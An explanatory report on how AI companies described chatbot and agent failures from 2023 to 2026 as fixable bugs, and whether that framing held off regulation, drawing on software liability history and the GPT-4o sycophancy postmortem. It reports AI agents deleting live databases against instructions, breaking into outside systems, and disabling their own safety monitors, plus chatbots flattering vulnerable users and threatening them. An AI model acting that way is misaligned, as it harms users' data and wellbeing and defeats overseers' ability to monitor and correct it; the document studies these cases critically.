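# AI agent failures explained as fixable bugs, 2023–2026, and whether the explanation held off regulation

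## What does it mean to call an AI failure a fixable bug?

Between 2023 and 2026, AI companies had to explain a series of failures in public. Chatbots flattered their users or praised Hitler. AI systems with access to other software deleted customers' data and broke into outside computers. The companies usually gave a *bug explanation*, describing the failure as a specific fault that they had fixed or soon would, such as a bad update, an unauthorised edit or a missing permissions check. Software companies routinely publish such explanations, and many are true. They matter for public policy because once a fault is fixed, legislators seem to have little left to do. Whether bug explanations kept governments from regulating AI depends partly on what officials did and partly on what kind of failure occurred.

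### How an agent acts

A plain chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent also acts through tools, such as by running commands or calling web services. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, defines an agent more broadly, as any AI system that perceives inputs, reasons over them with some autonomy and takes actions toward a user's goals.

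*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent works. An agent combines a large language model, which is a program trained to continue text, with a second program called the harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot run anything itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which file to read or which command to run. The harness may ask the user for approval before it executes the call. It then sends the result back to the model, which produces the next call. One session can include hundreds of these rounds.

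A tool call's reach depends on credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. An agent on someone's laptop runs with that person's privileges. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts with no file restrictions configured, so an approved command can reach authentication keys stored on the machine. A database that accepts a valid key will carry out a deletion command whether a person or a model wrote it.

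### Bugs and learned behaviour

An ordinary software bug can be traced to a specific place. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) catalogues faults in the code of agent systems, most of which would be familiar to any programmer. The largest group of root causes, 101 cases or 28%, came from mismatched data formats, where a model or tool passed loosely structured output to a component that expected something stricter. Another 79 came from changes in outside libraries the agent depended on. In one case, an agent failed to start because a template file was missing from the expected folder. Adding the file fixes the problem, and a programmer can write a test that will fail if the fault returns.

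A learned behaviour, unlike an ordinary bug, has no single location in the code. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output looks right on the training material, and a tendency to flatter, or to delete files when asked to archive them, is spread through those numbers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares an old attack on databases with a newer one on language models. In both, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system should treat as data. Database programmers solved the problem at its root with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from ever interpreting the input as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. David C advises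 reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and distrusting any product that claims to stop them.

Developers can train the model further, reword its instructions, monitor what it does or limit what it can access. These steps can help a great deal, but they are not a repair in the way that replacing the missing template file is. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* relays the same judgement from an international assessment, which found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

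Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space on a server and adds "do not delete data" to the prompt. The warning becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next tool call, so a destructive call becomes less likely. But the model may still generate a command that removes a folder of old order records, because the prompt leaves unclear whether old records count as data. If, to use invented numbers, the warning cuts wrongful deletions from one task in 100 to one in 10,000, a company that runs 50,000 tasks a month should still expect about five wrongful deletions a month, down from 500.

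Now suppose the company gives the agent a database credential that can read and add records but cannot delete them. The model may produce the same deletion command, but the database will always reject it, whatever led the model to produce it. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes prompt instructions, which shape what the model tries to do, from permission rules, which the surrounding program enforces.

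But the block has to be applied in the right place. A Claude Code rule that forbids the deletion command "rm" matches the text of the command, and Anthropic cautions that it does not stop the same program from being run in another form. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which similar filters failed because they checked a command's wording and missed its effect. A sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections, is more robust. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the computer's operating system enforces these limits, so they do not rely on good intentions.

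Among 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues counted 56 in which the agent did not follow instructions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) lists only 8 such cases among 199 incidents. Much of the gap is probably due to method, since its labellers chose the single best-fitting cause for each incident, whereas Zhong and colleagues let causes overlap. Neither figure is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. In the best-known case, from July 2025, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database (one that a business depends on to operate) despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens with that case and concludes that "Agent failures are system failures", meaning that a model's behaviour does harm in combination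 with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

Zhong and colleagues found the model to be a cause in 168 of their 290 reports and the harness in 218. Those add up to 386, so at least 96 reports must involve both. In such a case, a company can truthfully say that a permission check was missing and that it has added one, but the model will be as likely as before to issue the wrong command.

### Four kinds of explanation

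The public explanations sort roughly into four kinds: a faulty change, misconfigured access, user error, and a learned tendency of the model.

A company that blames a faulty change is telling the public that the system worked until somebody altered it. The natural remedy is a rollback to an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic, or prone to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. Elon Musk's company xAI also blamed changes for two episodes of extremist output from its chatbot Grok in 2025. The company, at least, can check this kind of explanation fairly easily by undoing the change and seeing whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the change was a trigger, but the model may still respond the same way to the next bad instruction.

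Blaming misconfigured access places the fault in the model's environment. The Israeli firm Irregular ran security tests in which models from several companies reached the internet and hacked real systems. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed a configuration error and denied that the models had subverted any safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said it took less than a day. He has released few technical details, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Even if his account is accurate, a configuration error explains how the models reached the internet but not why they hacked systems there. In Meta's case, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, a misconfiguration gave the model internet access, and the model then exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service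 and changed a company's internal systems.

Calling a failure user error moves the blame to the customer. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a large US retailer whose email bot sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because an employee had made a mistake in its instructions. (The anecdote comes from an executive at a firm that sells employee-monitoring software, who has an interest in telling it.) The article also cites a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would hold the employee who used the tool responsible for a serious AI mistake, another quarter would hold that employee's manager responsible, and only around 10% would hold the vendor responsible. So when a vendor blames the user, many of its customers are already inclined to agree.

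The last kind of explanation puts the cause in the model itself. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI attributed its agents' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to misaligned behaviour, meaning that the agents pursued their goal by methods nobody intended. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened monitoring systems during internal coding work. "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior", the company said, as quoted in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). It was unsure whether the models had followed instructions too zealously or had a specific inclination to evade monitoring, both of which are learned tendencies.

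Attributing a failure to a faulty change or misconfigured access is a bug explanation almost by definition, since it identifies a fault and a repair. Blaming the user also makes the product look sound, but the developer may have nothing to fix. Admitting that the failure came from a learned tendency is a bug explanation only if the company also claims to have trained the tendency away.

Admitting that a model is misaligned is not always more candid than calling the failure a bug. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that talk of misaligned agents hides decisions by managers, who set the agents' goals and guardrails and let the tests go on after warnings. It treats the Hugging Face intrusion as a conventional failure of safeguards and argues that calling it a mystery of machine behaviour helps to build the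 company's defence. It is an opinion piece written to influence the official investigations, but it is right that a company can escape blame by attributing a failure to the model as well as to a coding error.

### What a company statement does

Political communication research calls this framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an interpretation of its cause, a moral judgement, or a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things, though many do none. A frame's omissions may matter as much as what it includes. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers described a programme as saving 200 people, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble.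 When they described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

In a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), for example, xAI said it had carefully investigated Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 and had traced the "root cause" to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot".

This wording presents the problem as a malfunction with a single root cause, an update. It contains almost no judgement. xAI apologises earlier in the statement, but here it credits itself with "careful investigation" and does not say who wrote the update. The sentence does not include a remedy, but it implies that removing the update would fix the problem. In the next sentence, xAI adds that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

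Other reporting supplies details that xAI left out of that sentence. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* describes the fault as an outdated instruction in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's text. The instruction led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. So the "code" at issue included an instruction to a language model, which is advice in the sense of the deletion example above. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also found that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had told Grok in its published instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI could have described much the same facts by writing, "We instructed our model in a way that made it echo extremists." Readers would then have known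 who gave the instruction, and might have asked why the model complied.

### When would an explanation have held off regulation?

Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, and the same caution applies here. To *forestall* regulation is to keep a government from acting that would otherwise have acted. (Some scholars call this preempting regulation, which invites confusion with federal preemption, the overriding of state laws by a US federal law.)

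The idea is plausible. In experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry joined. However, the experiments concerned environmental programmes, and one company's account of one failure is a much weaker signal. It might even backfire by drawing officials' attention to a problem they had overlooked.

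For a bug explanation to have forestalled regulation in a given case, four things must be true:

1. The developer offered a bug explanation.
2. Officials knew of the failure.
3. Officials were otherwise willing and able to act.
4. They held back because of the explanation.

Evidence that a developer offered the explanation is easy to find. A dated statement or postmortem (a published account of what went wrong and what will change) is enough. The date matters because an explanation that appeared after officials had lost interest cannot have caused them to lose it.

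Letters, subpoenas and questions at hearings show what officials knew. In July 2025 a congressional task force wrote to xAI about Grok. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) cites the company's earlier claim of an "unauthorized modification" and asks what checks it had since put in place. Officials may not know about failures inside companies. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the think tank CNAS (2026) noted that incidents that laboratories identify may not always reach the authorities, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that no federal rule required companies to report on internal models or incidents.

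A regulator's willingness to act would show in a drafted bill, an opened inquiry, or a public commitment. Its ability to act depends on the law. An agency needs jurisdiction, and many laws let it step in only when the harm reaches a set level, called an incident threshold. An official who opposed AI regulation on principle, or whose statute did not cover a deleted database, would have done nothing regardless of what the company claimed.

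It is by far the hardest to show that officials held back because of the explanation. The best evidence would be an official's own record, such as a closing letter or a withdrawn bill that cites the repair as the reason. Without such a record, one could compare how governments treated similar failures that were and were not explained as bugs. Cases where officials repeated the company's account and pressed on anyway count against the claim. The task force's letter is some evidence of this, though asking questions takes much less effort than legislating. The absence of a law proves very little, since most product failures don't lead to one.

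### The cases

| Date | Case |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users. |
| May 2025 | Grok engages in Holocaust denial; xAI cites an "unauthorized modification". |
| July 2025 | Grok praises Hitler; xAI blames an update to a code path. |
| July 2025 | A Replit agent reportedly deletes a live database during a freeze on changes. |
| April 2026 | An agent in the coding tool Cursor wipes the database of the software company PocketOS. |
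| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI cites misaligned behaviour. |
| August 2026 | Meta confirms that its model breached another company during a test; it blames Irregular's misconfiguration. |
| October 2026 | Two OpenAI agents disable or weaken monitoring; OpenAI has no satisfying explanation. |

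## Where did the practice of patching and disclaiming liability come from?

AI companies took the bug explanation from the software industry. Software firms have long released products before finding all their faults, then fixed what users reported and published a list of the changes. Their contracts make customers bear most of the cost of a failure. This arrangement suits products whose faults mostly waste people's time. Regulators of medical devices and cars, whose faults can kill, have not let manufacturers rely only on patches and disclaimers.

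### Patches and postmortems

When software came on disks, a company had to mail new disks to every customer to fix a bug. Once customers were online, it could send everyone a patch for almost nothing, and it often became cheaper to release early than to keep testing. In October 2003, Microsoft began issuing security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. The operator of a web service can change the program on its own servers many times a day, and customers may learn of a change only from the release notes, if at all. Hosted chatbots work the same way, so a developer can replace a model overnight.

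For bigger failures, engineers write a postmortem. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the "blameless" kind in a 2012 essay, drawing on safety work in fields such as aviation and medicine. An engineer who expects punishment will hide what happened, so investigators ask why the action seemed sensible at the time. If someone deletes live data because the test and live screens look identical, a blameless postmortem would recommend changing the screens, because firing that person wouldn't fix them. Google adopted the method and described it in its 2016 book on running large services.

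The method is a good one inside a company, but a published account that blames no engineer can also leave out the managers who chose the launch date or ignored a warning. Outsiders need that information to judge whether the company was careless.

### Who pays when software fails

Software licences commonly provide the program "as is". In the United States, courts have generally applied the Uniform Commercial Code, a model sales law that nearly every state has adopted, to packaged software. Under the Code, a merchant's sale carries an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but the seller can disclaim it. A written disclaimer has to be conspicuous, which is why these clauses so often appear in capital letters. Another clause usually caps damages at what the customer paid and excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits. Vendors' 2026 terms for AI agents continue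 this practice.

Under the code, if a seller of consumer goods tries to exclude damages for personal injury, courts presume the clause is unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. They don't presume this when a clause excludes damages for commercial losses.

The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program made by Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. After winning the job, it discovered that its bid was about $1.95 million too low, and it blamed a bug in the program. Other customers had apparently run into the same bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the software licence, which let Mortenson recover no more than the licence fee.

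A customer might try to get around the contract by suing for negligence or a defective product, but the economic loss rule usually blocks this. The rule's best-known statement is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which concerned ship turbines that had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that the ships' operators could not recover in tort, the branch of law that deals with injuries outside contract. That was a maritime case, but most states apply some version of the rule to ordinary products. If a defective product injures someone or burns down a neighbouring building, the victim can sue in tort, but a buyer who has only lost money has to rely on the contract, under which the product was sold "as is".

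The rule does not cover damage to "other property", and it is not settled whether deleted data counts as such damage. Other exceptions include fraud and some cases of false information.

This arrangement has a reasonable defence. If a fault in a $600-a-year program loses a customer a $400,000 contract, the vendor could not have known how much that customer had at stake. The customer did know, and could have kept backups or bought insurance. A vendor that had to cover every such loss would charge everyone more. But a small business cannot negotiate the terms, and a vendor that owes at most $600 has little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to prevent the loss. When one bad update reaches many customers at once, as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, the uncompensated losses can be enormous.

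The public also learns less, because lawsuits force companies to hand over internal records and a $600 claim rarely becomes a lawsuit, so the vendor's own postmortem is often the only detailed account of the failure. US rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof that the product was defective. Announcing a fix therefore carries little legal risk, although plaintiffs may still be able to use other statements from a postmortem in court.

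### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, when only eleven of the machines were in use. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to keep the beam safe. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

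In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single dose. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a small switch that reported the position of the turntable, which moves the right equipment into the beam. It changed the switch system and the related software, and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000. But in its final report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL admitted that it could only suspect the cause. The FDA audited the changes, and hospitals went back to normal operation.

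That December a machine with the new switches burned a patient in Yakima, Washington. According to Leveson and Turner, the hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the added safety devices and the claimed improvement. AECL also told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury. The confident announcement of a fix had made the staff, who were best placed to notice the next failure, less likely to recognise it.

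Two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after radiation overdoses from a Therac-25 therapy machine in March and April 1986. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the machine's operator until they could reproduce the fault. If the operator corrected a mistyped treatment mode within about eight seconds, part of the program missed the correction. As a temporary fix, the manufacturer, AECL, wrote to hospitals asking them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over the contacts beneath. The FDA declared the machine defective and told AECL to notify its customers again, because the letter had described neither the defect nor the danger.

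From then on the FDA demanded evidence that AECL's repairs would work. It could do so because federal radiation law required AECL to get the agency's approval for its corrective plan. In September 1986 AECL wrote that its plan "virtually eliminates the possibility of lethal doses" like those in Tyler. FDA staff replied by asking for a documented test plan and for evidence that the changes would not break something else. The FDA and AECL were still exchanging drafts on 17 January 1987, when a second Yakima patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86. AECL traced this overdose to a different software flaw.

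An AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the accident, but AECL had not yet installed them. If he was right, the accident shows the danger of leaving a planned fix uninstalled, rather than of installing one that fails. In February the FDA had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine, and the restriction lasted until August. The final plan included more than 20 hardware and software changes.

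Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each flaw as it turned up did not make the machine safe, since "there will always be another bug". The Therac-20 supports their conclusion. It had the same flaw as the Tyler machine, but when students in Chicago triggered it by typing in unusual sequences, they only blew fuses, because separate circuits kept the beam off. Giving an AI agent a database credential that cannot delete anything limits the damage from its errors in the same way.

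The regulators also fell short. Canadian officials asked AECL for further safety changes in November 1985, but the company had not made them when the Tyler accidents happened. US hospitals had no duty to report accidents until the law changed in 1990.

### When a patch is a recall

Tesla patches its cars much as a phone maker patches phones, by sending new software over the air. Under US federal vehicle safety law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and the owners, and must provide a free remedy. This is legally a recall even when the remedy is an over-the-air update. In 2023, Elon Musk complained that the word was "anachronistic" for a software update.

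Whether a software fix counts as a recall has practical consequences. In 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped its Autopilot driver-assistance system detect emergency vehicles' lights, and NHTSA wrote to ask why the company had not filed a recall. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. The following April, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate.

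A chatbot developer can make the same kind of change and call it an improvement. Congress has given no agency comparable authority over general-purpose chatbots or coding agents, so usually no one is responsible for asking whether the developer should have notified users or for checking that the fix worked.

### The habits reach chatbots

In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the bot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like its list of rules, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*. When he asked it for information about himself, it called him "a threat to my security and privacy", as The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* reports. Other users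 found that it might insult their looks or compare them to Hitler, O’Brien wrote in *Is Bing too belligerent?*

Microsoft responded as a software company would. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, it blamed chat sessions of 15 or more questions. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*, the company gave two causes: long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person questioning it. On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is a question and its reply.

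The cap was a real control because it ended long conversations regardless of what the model was about to write. It did less about tone, since the model's tendency to answer hostility with hostility came from its training and a user could be hostile in the first message. Microsoft was fairly candid for the period, because it named tone as well as conversation length and said only that it believed these were the causes. But it described the conditions under which the model misbehaved without explaining why a search assistant would make threats at all.

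Within days Microsoft announced that it would relax the limits. It now said it had imposed them because of "a handful of cases" that internal testing would not typically find, and that it expected to find such cases by testing in the open with a limited group. In later release notes, Microsoft listed replies that appeared "defensive or adversarial" among the behaviours it had improved, along with a new control for the bot's tone and a turn counter. Digital Trends (2023) reported that the limits had risen to ten turns per conversation and 120 a day by 8 March. The Microsoft executive who announced the increase cited "steady progress with quality of experience" and gave no figures.

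Air Canada tried to disclaim liability as well as patch its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. When Moffatt produced a screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". She said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the bot, but it still refused the refund.

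British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

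Moffatt v. Air Canada is narrower than the principle it is often cited to prove, that companies must answer for their AI. Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which covers people who reasonably rely on careless false information. That fits a chatbot misstating a refund policy much better than an agent deleting a customer's files. The tribunal also did not decide whether contract terms could have protected the airline. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never supplied the relevant text, so the defence failed for lack of evidence. A company that produced a clear disclaimer might do better. The case does show that a promise to fix the chatbot did not settle the claim of a customer it had already misled.

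### Europe makes software a product

The European Union is changing part of this arrangement by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. Liability is strict. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that claimants must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

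Lawyers' summaries differ by a day on when the new rules start. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) says they cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an official correction changed this to after 8 December, so a product launched on the 9th is covered. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. For AI models that their developers change every few weeks, which rules apply could depend on what counts as substantial.

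EU countries must also pass national laws to implement the directive by 9 December. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith found that three had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven had taken only initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Under general EU law, a person cannot normally enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, someone harmed by defective software may have to wait for the national law or sue under the old one.

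A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect arose after the product left its hands. The directive's most important change for bug explanations is to remove that defence where the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. Blaming a bad update is then no excuse, and may help the claimant prove the case. Courts will also be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if they refuse, which would make outsiders less dependent on the companies' postmortems. Companies can still patch without fear that the patch alone will prove the earlier version defective, because the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one followed.

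The directive still does not cover most business losses. It covers destroyed or corrupted data only if the data are not used for professional purposes. Eversheds Sutherland describes a narrower exclusion, for data used "exclusively" for professional purposes, but in the directive that word belongs to the exclusion for other property. The Legal 500 follows the directive's wording on data. The difference would matter to a self-employed photographer who kept the same pictures as family souvenirs and to advertise the business.

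A company whose production database an agent wiped has no claim under the directive, however it used the data, because only natural persons can claim. Purely financial loss, such as a week's missed sales, does not by itself create liability either. A person whose AI assistant deletes family photographs could have a claim, but there would probably be little to compensate if the photographs could be restored from a free backup.

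Britain may follow. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability regime. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and The Legal 500 expects a final report late that year. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring back separate liability rules for AI. A Green member told the other side, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". Since 1985, European product liability has covered the kind of harm an exploding charger does to a home or a person, but a firm that loses its customer records to a coding agent would still have to look first to its contract for compensation.

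## How did OpenAI explain the sycophantic GPT-4o update?

After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI responded as software companies usually do, by withdrawing the update, publishing a postmortem and promising more careful releases. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users by OpenAI's count.

### From rollout to postmortem

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". The Decoder (2025) noted on 26 April that there was no official changelog and that Altman had already conceded the model "glazes too much", slang for gushing praise.

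Users soon found that ChatGPT praised bad ideas. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the New York Times investigation that reported the exchange, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technologists, describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking their truth.

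OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next few days. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid breaking anything else. In a 29 April post reproduced in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, Altman said the rollback went to free users first, with paying users to follow later that day.

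OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, went up late on 29 April (VentureBeat, 2025). In it, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but explained little about how that had changed the model. The second, a long postmortem, followed on 2 May.

### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to continue text, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, and others whether it is safe, whether users like it, or whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects what the model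 learns.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

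An example with invented numbers shows how changes that each look harmless can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a user asks about putting their savings into a doubtful business, and the model writes an honest reply and a flattering one. The primary signal scores the honest reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering reply 4. The new thumbs signal scores them 4 and 9, because people enjoy praise. Another new signal, which rewards a warm tone, scores them 4 and 8. The total reward is the weighted sum of the three scores.

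| Weights | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Primary 0.7, thumbs 0.3 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| Primary 0.7, warmth 0.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Primary 0.4, thumbs 0.3, warmth 0.3 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

With either new signal alone, the honest reply still scores higher, so an engineer testing the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. With both, the primary signal's weight drops to 0.4 and the flattering reply scores higher. Training on that reward over very many prompts would teach the model to flatter. Correcting the reward weights afterwards would improve the next round of training but would not change the model already trained with the bad ones, so OpenAI had to replace the whole model.

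It isn't clear how new the influence of user feedback was. In its first post, OpenAI said it routinely used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, but in its second it described the data as an "additional" signal introduced in this update. Both can be true if earlier models used the data differently. People involved in the training told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that OpenAI had trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between millions of pairs of answers. The thumbs signal probably strengthened an existing tendency to please people.

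### Why the review missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions ("offline evaluations") and had experts chat with the model to get a feel for it ("vibe checks"). It also ran safety tests and an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's.

The offline tests generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to well-meaning users could pass. No deployment test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, a decision it described as "the wrong call".

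The A/B test was a particularly poor safeguard against flattery because its measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, much the same information that had helped push the model towards flattery in training. Users who enjoy a flattering answer will reward it in the test too.

OpenAI's postmortem said sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, and the employees were speaking months later, with hindsight. Still, the postmortem suggests that testers had only a vague hunch, although some had apparently identified the problem.

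OpenAI also says little in the postmortem about its commercial reasons for launching the update. Four employees said that the winning version, known internally as HH, made A/B testers more likely to come back every day, and by then the return rate had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among its A/B metrics but doesn't say that it wanted people to use ChatGPT more often, which officials would want to know about a product that flatters its users.

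Sycophancy was already a known problem. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and at least two sets of test questions were public. OpenAI could have measured the behaviour before the launch if it had made that a priority.

### A release error or a trained tendency?

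The postmortem was well received. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had found OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin" but was delighted with the postmortem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, he compared it to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". The analyst firm Constellation Research (2025) made the same comparison in *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, and added that large language models "are simply software".

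Some of the praise is deserved. OpenAI explained its training process, admitted that it had overruled its own experts, and left its conclusions open to revision. Few companies publicly admit that they made the wrong decision. But nearly all the remedies in the long postmortem concern how OpenAI approves, tests and announces launches. This treats sycophancy as a failure of pre-launch review, although training had produced it. The shorter post was better on this point because it promised to refine "core training techniques".

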